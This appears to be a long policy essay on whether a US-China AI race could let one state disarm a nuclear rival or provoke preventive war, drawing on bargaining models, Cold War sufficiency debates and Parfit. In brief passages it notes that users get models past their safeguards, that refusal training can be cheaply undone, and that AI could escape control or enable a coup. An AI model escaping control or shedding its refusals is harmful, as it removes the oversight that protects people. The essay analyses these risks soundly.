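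The 1950s are a closer parallel to an AI leap, since by then the Soviet Union had an arsenal to disarm. Pimpale thinks the United States could briefly have destroyed that arsenal without suffering serious retaliation, but it did not. This is stronger evidence of restraint, although it still comes from one country, and a Chinese or American government with a decisive lead in AI might choose differently.

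Officials often compare superintelligence to the atomic bomb, but the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions that comparison. An AI leader might be less restrained than the United States was, for at least two reasons. First, Pimpale estimates that more accurate weapons with smaller warheads could reduce the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, a toll similar to those of wars that governments have been willing to start. Second, a leader that knew its rival was only seven months behind would have to act before the rival caught up.

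The leader might not have to attack. Pimpale suggests that it could build its forces openly and wait for its rival to give in, since the rival would have no hope of retaliating. But building openly would also show the rival what it had to counter, and a threat that depends on an untested strike is easier to doubt than the threat of a bomb the world has seen explode.

### What a state can lose while it keeps its arsenal

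In Fearon's auction, a state can credibly risk nuclear war over its own survival but not over a minor interest, so nuclear weapons protect its survival much better. The table applies this to a state that has fallen far behind in AI but can still retaliate.

| What the state wants to protect | How well its arsenal protects it |
|---|---|
| Its own territory and government | Well, if the weapons would survive a first strike |
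| Disputed territory nearby | It depends on which side cares more |
| Partners and influence far away | Poorly |
| Economic independence | Hardly at all |

Goldstein and Salib use Ukraine to explain the third row. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading in 2022, because Ukraine's survival was not important enough to the United States to make a nuclear threat believable. Countries usually fight such wars with conventional weapons, and AI could give the leader in AI much better ones. Goldstein and Salib think that if the United States lost the race to AGI, it could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory. For example, it probably could not use a nuclear threat to stop China from expanding in the South China Sea.

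A leader could also make many small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a scenario in which the United States uses AI to gain an overwhelming conventional advantage around Taiwan while persuading China's elite that a war there would end in humiliation. The United States could also use deniable attacks to slow China's economy and military research. The essay acknowledges that this would be dangerous, because nobody can be sure which demand would provoke a nuclear war. The strategy might also fail. Winter-Levy describes the record of sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda against nuclear-armed states as extremely mixed, which understates how poor it is.

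Economic decline might do more damage than any of these demands. The essay predicts that Russia will become obsolete if American and Chinese factories can build more factories without human help, because Russia's oil and trade would then matter very little. It compares this with the Soviet Union, which collapsed partly because it could not afford the arms race. North Korea is a counterexample, because the Kim family is still in power even though the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times its economic output. North Korea's nuclear weapons deter an invasion, but China still has considerable influence over the country because it controls much of its coal and food imports.

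A country that fell far enough behind in AI could come to depend on a rival's systems. If its hospitals, banks and power stations all ran on the rival's AI, the rival could threaten to cut off access. The country's nuclear weapons would be of little help, because few people would believe that it would start a nuclear war over losing access to AI.

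## Whether fear of a leap would cause war before any leap occurs

A government that expects to become defenceless has a reason to attack while it still can. If it does, parity ends in war, even if its rival would never have gained a decisive advantage.

### Why two states might fail to make a deal

War destroys wealth that the two sides could have divided, so some peaceful settlement always leaves both better off than fighting. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) asks why states fight anyway. Sometimes one misjudges the other's strength or determination. But two states that know everything about each other can still go to war because of a commitment problem, which arises if one is growing stronger and cannot bind itself to keep a bargain later.

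Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods, and the winner of a war takes every prize from then on. Each state has a 0.5 chance of winning at first, but after the first period one state's chance falls to 0.05. If this declining state attacks immediately, it can expect 0.5 × 10 = 5, minus the damage it suffers in the war. If it keeps the peace, its rival can offer it all of the first prize. But from the second period on, the rival could win 95% of the remaining prizes on average by fighting, so it can't credibly promise to give up more than 5%. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 to the declining state, and attacking is the better choice if the damage would be less than 3.55.

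If the states split the prize equally in every period, each would get 5 without a war. But the other state can foresee that the rising state would gain by breaking this deal in the second period, because the rising state could then expect 8.55 from the last nine prizes instead of 4.5.

Powell states the general condition for war as a comparison between the shift in power and what the two sides save by not fighting. Leaving out the lower value of future gains, it is

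R₂ − R₁ > B − (R₁ + D₁)

R₁ is what the rising state could get by fighting now, R₂ is what it could get by fighting one period later, D₁ is what the declining state could get by fighting now, and B is the total value of the prizes. In the example, the left side is 8.55 − 5 = 3.55, and the right side is the cost of the war.

These numbers assume that the rising state would lose almost nothing in a later war, as might be true after an AI leap that gave it a decisive advantage. In Powell's own model, war always destroys part of the prize, so the rising state will concede more to avoid one. If war destroys 20% of every prize, fighting now is worth 4 to the declining state and peace is worth up to 3.16, so it still attacks. If war destroys 30%, fighting is worth 3.5 and peace about 4, so a deal is possible.

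The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls by 0.05 each period, from 0.5 in the first to 0.05 in the tenth. The rising state could then give it 0.95 of the first prize, 0.85 of the second and so on, down to 0.05 of the last. These shares add up to 5, as much as the declining state could expect from a war that did it no damage, and it would never do better by fighting. A slow decline therefore allows a deal that a sudden one rules out. If AI research does not accelerate sharply, this cause of war is much weaker.

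Powell also describes a cause of war that needs no shift in power. If two equal states must each spend 0.2 per period to stay level, peace is worth only 3 to each over ten periods. A war that ended the rivalry would be worth 5 minus its cost, so each would do better to fight if the war cost less than 2. Keeping up in AI is less of a burden than keeping up in warships, because companies earn money from the same chips and models.

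### How retaliation and doubt change the calculation

Nuclear weapons make war far more destructive. Suppose the declining state's losses in a nuclear war would total 20, twice the value of all ten prizes, because it would lose its cities as well as whatever the two sides were contesting. If the risk of nuclear war were the only drawback of attacking, a state that was certain of the coming leap would attack if it estimated that risk at less than about 18%. That is an alarmingly high risk for a government to accept, but no government could be certain of a leap.

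The table shows the effect of doubt, assuming the two states remain equal if no leap happens. Peace without a leap is therefore worth up to 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5.

| Chance of a leap | Most that peace can be worth | Attack pays if war costs less than | Highest nuclear risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.45 | 3.55 | 18% |
| 60% | 3.07 | 1.93 | 10% |
| 40% | 3.88 | 1.12 | 6% |
| 20% | 4.69 | 0.31 | 2% |
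| 10% | 5.10 | Never | None |

The example also assumes that an attack settles the contest permanently. An attack on data centres would probably only delay the leap. Each period of delay is worth roughly 0.45 to the declining state, the difference between a 0.5 and a 0.05 share, so one period would justify a nuclear risk of about 2%. A delay is worth more to a state that can use it to catch up. A six-month delay would nearly cover China's average lag of seven months.

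### How likely a preventive attack is

Patell and Guest place two groups at opposite extremes on the likelihood of preventive conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed deterrence by sabotage (MAIM), consider it very likely. They expect governments to see a high chance of a leap and little to lose by attacking.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), researchers at RAND, analysed three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and judged the probability of war over an expected leap to be low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. It says the danger depends on the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import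 AI 430*). The pressure to attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages that arrive quickly and last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a government that is behind can expect time to catch up, so it has less reason to attack.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by another RAND researcher, gives more practical reasons. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress is also unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

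These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they are partly about different acts. Delaney's estimates for MAIM imply about a 42% chance that China will come to fear an American superintelligence and delay it by at least six months through sabotage. Delaney lists possible attacks in order of severity, from hacking and hiring criminals to cut cables, to assassinating researchers, to using missiles and nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks each is much less likely than the milder ones, so a 42% chance of sabotage is compatible with a low chance of war.

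A milder attack, such as hacking a single training run, might delay a laboratory by only a few weeks, and an attack large enough to delay it by six months would be harder to hide. Several small attacks could also provoke the war that each was meant to avoid. Delaney adds that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. In that case, fear of a leap might widen a war that had started for other reasons.

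The RAND paper also found that states were more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The worked example suggests why, if we suppose that the leader has a 0.95 chance of winning a war now but expects this to fall to 0.5 when its rival catches up. Fighting is worth 9.5 minus the losses from war, and peace is worth at most 5.5, so the leader gains by attacking if those losses are below 4. That is slightly more than the 3.55 the declining state would accept in the original example, and a leader with a decisive advantage would also expect smaller losses. It would also know that AGI worked, whereas a government trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast. The danger of war may therefore be greatest after one state has made the leap, when it could attack the follower to keep its lead.

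### Beliefs about AI and the real thing

The numbers in these calculations are leaders' estimates. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who contributed a chapter to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for deterrence than how close it really is. Even if Fearon is right that no AI could reliably disarm a nuclear power, a government might attack because it believes one could. Leaders might also fail to react to a real leap because they had dismissed the possibility.

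Mueller points to Japan in 1941, when strategic desperation led it into a disastrous war. He thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive loss in the AI race might feel similarly desperate. But he thinks they may see no reason to attack. They might prefer to let American laboratories do the pioneering work, then steal the results and put them to use faster. Destroying the laboratories would interfere with that. He adds that wars between states have been rare for 80 years, and that leaders usually avoid war when they know the risks are large.

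If beliefs matter this much, warning governments about powerful AI can be dangerous. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma: it seems wrong to keep policymakers uninformed about what AI might do, but leaders who take its power seriously are more likely to consider an attack. Mueller advises the country in the lead not to oversell AGI's military potential. In September 2026, the American talk of winning did the opposite. Mueller doubts that the government could lower expectations much even if it tried, because AI companies attract investment by raising them.

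### Whether a slow or a fast approach is more dangerous

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the same collection that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows how far anyone else has got. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty about each other's capabilities and intentions contributed to repeated American-Soviet crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would rather see fast progress that rivals can observe. AGI might then help prevent wars by simulating how a blockade or a new set of sanctions would look to the other side.

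Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks the speed of change is the danger. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy, military contacts and thinking about deterrence, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. He warns that a state that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent could feel an overwhelming urge to strike first, even with incomplete information. Automated weapons might also escalate a clash before humans understood what was happening.

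Powell's argument supports Brundage on speed, because a sudden shift rules out deals that a gradual one allows. It also exposes a weakness in Kreps's remedy, because openness about AI would calm a rival only if it revealed something reassuring. In the 1930s, Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. If China could see that an American laboratory was a month away from a decisive advantage, its estimate of the chance of a leap would rise towards 100%, which is the most dangerous row of the table.

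The two also disagree about how soon advanced AI will arrive. In 2025, Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at a leading laboratory, which made Kreps's forecast look too slow, though Brundage's may still prove too fast. If such AI arrived sooner, the uncertainty that Kreps fears would last fewer years, but there would also be less time to build the habits and institutions that Brundage thinks prevented nuclear war during the Cold War.

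AI progress is much harder to observe than nuclear progress. In 1949, an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet nuclear test within days. Satellites can also count missiles, which are large. But much of what matters in AI is in data, code and private computer clusters.

| | Nuclear test | AI advance |
|---|---|---|
| What a rival can detect | Shock waves and fallout | Data centres, power use, chip purchases and published test scores |
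| What it learns | The other side has a working bomb | Roughly how much computing the other side can do |
| What stays hidden | The design and the number of bombs | The abilities of unreleased models and how developers achieved them |
| Is there a clear moment to react? | Yes, though it may be too late | No |

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* points out that the uncertainty this secrecy creates might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they cannot measure. A government that can't see into its rival's laboratories has to make the same estimate of the chance of a leap whether or not one is under way. If its estimate is 40%, it is less likely to attack a rival that is about to leap, and more likely to attack one that isn't, than if it could see inside.

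### Protection, threats and reassurance

Mueller groups the ways to avert a preventive attack into three approaches, which he calls "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond", and "reassure and reward".

A state can protect its AI by hiding or hardening data centres, spreading them out and keeping spare capacity. RAND's work on preventive attack also recommends this, according to Clark. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) builds a strategy around resilience that tries neither to win the race nor to slow it. Protection doesn't depend on anyone believing a promise, and spare data centres threaten a rival less than new missiles would. But the state has to pay most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can choose whichever target remains exposed. Protection could also bring an attack forward, because a rival that can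 sabotage American data centres this year but not next year faces a commitment problem of its own.

A state can protect itself by destroying its rival's means of attack before the rival uses them, but if the United States or China did this to the other, it could start the war it was trying to prevent.

Threats of retaliation are cheaper, since both countries already have powerful armed forces. They work best against large, open attacks. A state has less to fear if it doubts anyone can trace its sabotage, and it can learn from exact red lines how far it can safely go. Threatening retaliation in kind may also fail to deter the state that is behind, because it might willingly lose its weaker AI industry to destroy the leader's.

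A state can also discourage war by reassuring its rival, which makes peace more attractive. Mueller's examples include joint research, openness about AI projects and even leaving American AI infrastructure vulnerable to attack. But a state can't fully protect its data centres from sabotage while leaving them exposed as reassurance. Improving the ability to trace attacks avoids this conflict. It makes threats more believable and could keep a government from blaming its rival for an accident.

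A shared danger might also give rivals a reason to cooperate. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI to a game-theoretic model of the race, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. The risks alone do not solve the commitment problem, because a state that fears losing control of AI may still break an agreement once it thinks it can keep control.

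### Promises of restraint

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it had a decisive advantage. A promise is not enough, because a government that planned to dominate would make the same one. One possibility is a costly signal, which either reveals a government's intentions or gives it a reason to keep its word. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of cost.

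| When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken | A dominant state may no longer need a good reputation |
| Now, whatever it does later | Spending on research to make AI follow agreed rules | A state planning to dominate would pay too |
| Later, whatever it does | Continuing to fund that research | The same |
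| Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party | The assets may be worth less than domination |

The second and third kinds fail because a state that plans to dominate has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack than a peaceful state does, so it is at least as willing to make sacrifices to appear restrained. In Patell and Guest's model, a promise backed by a penalty is believable only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination. In the worked example, the rising state gains 4.05 by abandoning an equal split after the first period, so the penalty for abandoning it would have to be at least 4.05.

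Two problems make such a penalty hard to arrange. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that AI could make a state so powerful and rich that a penalty which looks enormous today becomes trivial. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. The officials who made the promise may leave office, or they may find domination more appealing once it is easy, so a penalty that is large enough now may be too small later.

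Domestic law could make a first strike somewhat harder to launch. Congress could demand a say before any first strike and close the loopholes that let presidents keep covert operations from most of its members. The wording would matter. A 2014 war powers bill, which never passed, covered combat involving members of the armed forces that was expected to last more than a week. An AI-enabled strike might involve no soldiers and be over in a day, so a law with similar wording might not cover it. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons were nearly ready.

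A state could face a larger penalty for attacking if it held assets abroad. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This avoids the question of when to return the assets, since the United States could use the chips while they stayed abroad. But a state strong enough to overwhelm its rival might also be able to take back the chips, unless the host acted quickly.

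Such measures may not have to reassure a rival completely. Before a rival expects to be destroyed, it has to believe three things: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy the rival. If China gave each a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, it would put the overall danger at about 34%. In the worked example, it would then attack if its losses from war would be below 0.89. If American restraint halved the third probability to 35%, the overall danger would fall to 17%, and China would attack only if its losses would be below 0.19. If the overall danger were below about 12%, China would not gain from attacking even if war caused it no losses. A rival that expected to catch up would also need reassurance for only a few years.

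Delaney is more sceptical, because it is hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it once it was dominant. But Delaney notes that domination might not be worth pursuing even for a dominant United States. A conflict with China would divert resources from an economy that was growing explosively, and a few surviving warheads could still destroy American cities. This makes restraint more believable, because the United States would have selfish reasons for it.

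### Limits built into machines

The surest way to solve a commitment problem is to make the promise impossible to break. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. The United States might build AI that cannot design weapons that could disarm a rival or carry out devastating cyberattacks, or AI that can but always refuses. It could begin by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its models should behave.

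Present technology can't guarantee either kind of limit. Users regularly get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with access to a model's parameters can cheaply undo its training to refuse. A harmless-looking model might also help to invent a better sensor or engine that the armed forces could use without any AI. And a model that always refused to help with an attack might still help to build a successor that didn't. A rule that bound every later generation of models would also be dangerous, because people might be unable to correct a mistake in it.

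Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that could fire only after an enemy attacked, an idea that Eric Drexler proposed in 1987. Such a weapon would need a reliable way to identify the attacker, and both sides would have reasons to feed it false information. A missile that disabled itself outside a defined area would be easier to verify, since it would only need to detect its own location. Such weapons would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the arsenal.

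Limits on chips might be more practical, because advanced AI needs many of them and few companies can make them. Aarne and Petrie have proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are mechanisms built into AI hardware to enforce agreed limits on what it could run. They discuss using these to preserve a balance of power even if one country would otherwise pull far ahead. If the limits were in place before the leap, neither state would have to trust what the other said afterwards.

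Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, try to avoid the problem that inspectors would learn military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on separate hardware. This would make some military uses easier to count, but it would not stop a civilian laboratory from making the leap.

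A hardware guarantee also has to cover nearly all the chips that matter. Brundage thinks governments can roughly estimate a rival's computing power. But he notes that it is hard to tell who controls a given data centre or what it is used for, and that better algorithms get more out of the same chips. China would be especially difficult to cover, because it would have to reveal where its smuggled chips were. The United States would have to open its own data centres to a country it suspects of stealing its models.

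The technology for flexible guarantees may take several years to develop, according to its designers. If AI research accelerates before then, the two governments would have to rely on promises during the months when promises are hardest to believe.

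## What each answer means for a state that seeks only security

A government that wants only to keep its citizens safe has to choose a policy before anyone can answer these questions, but it can work out what each answer would require. The questions that matter most are whether a lead in AI fades or grows, and whether a large lead could let a state disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

| | A large lead cannot disarm a rival | A large lead can disarm a rival |
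|---|---|---|
| **Leads fade** | Keep a secure deterrent | Stay close enough behind the leader |
| **Leads grow** | Keep a secure deterrent and build resilience against coercion | Agree on shared limits or seek supremacy |

If AI leads fade and do not allow the leader to disarm anyone, a state that seeks only security can safely be second. It needs nuclear forces that would survive a first strike and ordinary protection against cyberattacks. It might lose some income and influence, but a standard based only on security does not count those as losses of safety.

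If leads grow but never let the leading state disarm its rivals, the follower keeps its territory but becomes easier to coerce. It needs to run its essential services on AI that it controls, and it should start early because independence gets more expensive as the gap widens. It also has to keep checking its deterrent, since an arsenal that could survive an attack by a rival with AI four times as good might not survive one by a rival with AI 400 times as good.

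If leads fade but a state could use a large one to disarm its rival, the danger comes from temporary gaps, and how far behind a state can safely be depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose the leader needs AI four times as capable as the follower's to disarm it. If capability doubles every year, the follower can safely be almost two years behind, so China's average lag of seven months would be safe. If capability doubles every three months, a six-month lag is too long. The follower never has to overtake the leader, but it has to catch up faster as progress accelerates.

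A state that seeks only security has a direct reason to pursue supremacy if leads grow and a state with a large lead can disarm its rival, but not otherwise. Under those conditions, parity is unstable in both senses, because a small lead left alone becomes a large one, and a large one leaves the follower defenceless. The leading state could protect its citizens by staying ahead permanently, but the trailing state would be left with shared limits or sabotage. Of these policies, only shared limits could keep both countries safe.

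A secure deterrent and resilience are useful in all four cases, because they also increase the lead a rival would need to disarm the state. A bid for supremacy helps in only one case but is dangerous in all of them, because the rival doesn't know which case applies either.

### Enough or more

American governments faced a similar choice between having enough nuclear weapons and having more than the Soviet Union. According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XXXIV*, Richard Nixon learned when he became president in January 1969 that the Soviet Union had reached rough strategic parity. A week after his inauguration, a reporter asked what superiority could mean when each side could destroy the other. Nixon replied in *The President's News Conference* (1969) that parity did not rule out war, because wars usually start when each side thinks it can win. But he said superiority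 would push the other side to arm faster. He preferred the word "sufficiency", which he credited to his adviser Henry Kissinger.

In June 1969, the National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* defined "sufficiency" through four planning rules. The right-hand column below gives a suggested AI equivalent for each.

| Rule in 1969 | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Be able to retaliate well enough to deter an all-out surprise attack | Keep nuclear forces that a rival with better AI could not find or disable |
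| Give the Soviet Union no incentive to strike first in a crisis | Leave a rival little to gain from an early attack on data centres or weapons |
| Prevent the Soviet Union from doing significantly more damage than it would suffer | Keep a rough balance in the harm each side could do with cyberattacks |
| Limit the damage from small attacks and accidental launches | Protect against criminals, terrorists and escaped AI agents |

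A state could follow all four rules without having better AI than its rival. The third rule compares the two sides but requires only that neither be far worse off.

Arms Control Wonk's *Sufficiency* (2013) explains the term "sufficiency" as partly a political compromise, because the Soviet Union would not sign a treaty that accepted American superiority and American hawks would not accept a retreat from it. When deputy secretary of defence David Packard was asked what the term meant, he said it was a good word for speeches and meant nothing more. The rules did not stop the United States from building new weapons. A government that promises to build only "enough" AI could likewise keep raising its estimate of how much is enough.

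Nixon's 1971 foreign policy report made the idea somewhat stricter in *The Doctrine of Strategic Sufficiency*. American forces had to be strong enough to deter attack and prevent coercion, without giving the Soviet Union good reason to think they were meant for a disarming strike. Nixon said the United States was therefore strengthening its missile silos instead of adding missiles. It was also putting several warheads on each missile. He argued that the warheads were too few, too inaccurate and too weak to threaten Soviet silos, but Soviet planners had no guarantee that this would remain true.

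By then the Soviet Union had 1,440 land-based intercontinental missiles to America's 1,054, while the United States led in submarine missiles by 656 to 350, according to Time's *Nixon's World*. Nixon thought small differences like these had little military relevance. He also thought seeking a large advantage would be pointless, because the other side would spend whatever it took to restore the balance.

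Kissinger put the point more bluntly in Moscow in July 1974, when he asked, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" and "What do you do with it?" (reprinted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2024).

Paul Nitze had recently left the American negotiating team in protest, as Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger's Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. In *The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism*, he called for rough parity, not superiority. If superiority was meaningless, he asked, how much inferiority were Americans supposed to accept? He also thought the balance should be measured by how many warheads would survive a first strike and reach their targets, rather than by how many each side had.

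Nitze illustrated this with made-up figures for throw-weight, the payload that missiles can carry. An attack on America's silos, bombers and submarines might use about 7 million pounds of it. The Soviet Union was on course to have 10 million to 15 million, so it could attack and still hold a large force in reserve. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, describes his fear that the president would then have to surrender or attack Soviet cities, knowing that the Soviet Union would destroy American cities in return. A president was extremely unlikely to surrender, but Nitze thought the mere possibility encouraged the Soviet Union to take risks elsewhere.

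In 1976 Nitze told Jimmy Carter, then a presidential candidate, that by the mid-1980s American retaliation might kill only 4.5% of the Soviet population. Carter's other advisers objected that this was a worst case. Even a 4.5% loss would have meant roughly 12 million deaths, a strong deterrent to almost any government.

The strategist Colin Gray went much further than Nitze's call for parity, arguing in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Idea of Strategic Superiority* (1982) that true nuclear parity would be a catastrophe for the United States and its allies. Soviet conventional forces were stronger near Western Europe and the Persian Gulf, so the United States might have to use nuclear weapons first to avoid losing a war there. A threat to do so would be believable only if Americans could survive Soviet retaliation. Gray quoted the theorist Nicholas Spykman, who had written forty years earlier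 that "there is security only in being a little stronger".

Gray's argument is mainly about defending distant allies, so it is weaker for a government that cares only about its own citizens, but it still has some force because a war over allies could spread. In 1983 a presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft judged that a conventional war between the two blocs was the most likely way for a nuclear war to start. But superiority is not the only remedy. Kissinger concluded in *The Detente Dilemma* (1982) that under nuclear parity democracies had to build up conventional forces to avoid blackmail. For AI, this would mean strengthening whatever defences a rival's lead had weakened, without trying to overtake the rival in everything.

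Kissinger had by then disowned his question about superiority, telling the Senate in 1979 that it "reflected fatigue and exasperation, not analysis". He still thought the race was futile if both sides kept the balance, but he feared that future Soviet leaders would find a use for superiority if the United States dropped out. That fear is a good reason for a state to keep up with its rival, but not to seek supremacy.

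The Soviet Union never used its missiles to force an American surrender, but the United States kept modernising its forces, so history does not show how safe a bare minimum would have been. Sufficiency also depended on each side's ability to match the other, so Nixon's claim that large advantages were pointless would not apply to an AI lead that grew until no amount of spending could close it.

### An argument both sides can make

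If unstable parity gives the United States a reason to seek supremacy, it gives China the same reason. At most one of them can succeed, because only one side can hold a lead, even a small one.

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1979) studied a similar problem in ordinary morality, in which people have special obligations to their own children, friends and others close to them. *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* examines what happens when everyone meets these obligations. By Parfit's later definition, quoted by Adams (1989) in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, a theory is collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives them are "worse achieved than they would have been" if no one had.

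Suppose two parents can each protect either their own child from a minor injury or the other parent's child from a serious one. If each puts their own child first, both children suffer the serious injury, when they would have suffered only the minor one had each parent protected the other's child. So when both parents do exactly what their special obligations require, both children end up worse off.

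Parfit's argument extends to an AI race if governments have special obligations to their citizens, though he was not writing about one. Each government concludes that its citizens will be safe only if it gets far ahead, so both race. In the prisoner's dilemma used to justify racing, each then gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Both can seek supremacy even though only one could achieve it, and their citizens are less safe as a result.

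How much this matters depends on how a government justifies racing. Adams reports that Parfit thought common-sense morality "fails in its own terms" when it defeats itself, but a theory of self-interest does not. A theory of self-interest is advice to each person separately, and the advice can be good for each even if everyone does badly by taking it. A morality ought to work when everyone follows it. An American official who says only that racing serves American interests can therefore ignore Parfit's argument. An official who says that every state has a duty to protect its people, and that this duty requires supremacy, has to accept that China has the same duty and that both peoples are less safe when both states act on it.

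The best reply is that a state must still act if its rival will not stop. If one parent protects the neighbour's child while the neighbour protects their own, the first parent's child suffers both injuries, which is a poor way to meet a special obligation. Parfit's argument therefore supports a duty to seek mutual restraint, and to hold back if the other side does, but not a duty to hold back alone.

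*Against racing to AGI* takes no position on whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. It argues that no government can be certain of this, partly because a rival's choice depends on what it sees others do. A government that relies on this assumption should therefore test it by offering limits that both sides could check. The reported agreements of November 2026 contained no limits on AI research, so neither country has yet shown that the other would refuse such limits.

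### How supremacy could endanger the citizens it should protect

Even a successful bid for supremacy could harm the citizens it was meant to protect. The dangers that make up the Manhattan Trap are loss of control, a seizure of power at home and an attack by a frightened rival. For a state that seeks only security, each matters as much as foreign conquest if it does citizens as much harm.

*Against racing to AGI* uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain the danger of losing control of AI. In this model, AI is safe as long as a developer's most capable system stays below the level the developer knows how to make safe. Tests can show when a system is getting close to that level, but the warning is useless if the developer can't stop, and a government racing for supremacy will find stopping very hard. If racing also makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers have half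 as long to study each generation of AI, or use it in their safety work, before the next replaces it.

Supporters of racing reply that safety research itself needs better AI, both to study and to do the work. This is true of some technical problems. But a society also has to pass laws, negotiate treaties and decide how much to rely on AI, and better models do not necessarily speed these up. Even a perfectly obedient AI would not solve these problems and could make some of them worse.

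One of these is a seizure of power. *Against racing to AGI* cites work by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) on how a small group could use AI to take over. Coup leaders have usually needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and either group could refuse. If AI could do the work of both, the plotters would no longer need their cooperation. If the coup succeeded after the country had achieved supremacy, no foreign state would be strong enough to help its citizens.

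A government could reduce the danger of a coup by dividing control of the AI among several agencies and giving outsiders the right to inspect it. But these safeguards would also make the project less likely to win a race, because extra approvals take time and each additional person with access could leak secrets to a rival.

*Against racing to AGI* notes that some of the risks from AI may move in opposite directions. If AI turns out to be easy to control, it is less likely to take over by itself, but the people who control it are more likely to be able to misuse it. A government that had just solved the problem of control would therefore need stronger protection against misuse.

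A rival may also attack to prevent supremacy, and a state that seeks only security may provoke that attack without meaning to. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao on Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that played the board game Go better than any human. Chinese military researchers treated the private company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If Beijing views today's American AI laboratories the same way, an American government that seeks only security would have to reassure China about companies it does not fully control.

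A government that wants only security would give up very little by demonstrating restraint. Patell and Guest argue that restraint would benefit the United States, since a war with a near-equal power would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. The United States would mainly give up the ability to destroy its rival, and a government concerned only with security would have no use for that ability once its citizens were safe.

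A state still faces these dangers if it stays out of the race. A Chinese AI that escaped control could kill Americans too, and China could rule them if it gained supremacy. A government therefore has to compare the risk racing adds with the risk it removes.

### A lead to bargain with

A government might accept all this and still want a temporary lead so that it could negotiate from a strong position. It would need that lead only until both sides had accepted limits and could check compliance, whereas dominance would require keeping its rivals helpless indefinitely.

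A state that seeks only security could distinguish itself from one that seeks supremacy by publishing its terms early and stopping short of any capability that would let it disarm its rival. Because the state could break its published terms, the rival would also need to see it adopt restraints that are hard to reverse. Without them, the rival could not tell a temporary lead from the first stage of a bid for supremacy.

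The leading state also has to decide when to make the deal. According to Kissinger, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev offered in March 1974 to limit missiles with multiple warheads to 1,100 for the United States and 1,000 for the Soviet Union. The Americans wanted a larger advantage because the Soviet Union was ahead in other categories. The talks stalled, and by 1982 the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 such missiles. SALT II, a later arms control treaty, set the ceiling at 1,200. Kissinger blamed the failure largely on American domestic politics and admitted that no one can prove a missed opportunity. But his account illustrates how a leading state can lose its advantage by waiting for better terms.

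If the lead is growing, waiting favours the leader, and the follower needs a quick agreement. A bargain is probably easiest to reach while neither side knows whether the gap will grow or shrink, because both then risk losing by waiting.

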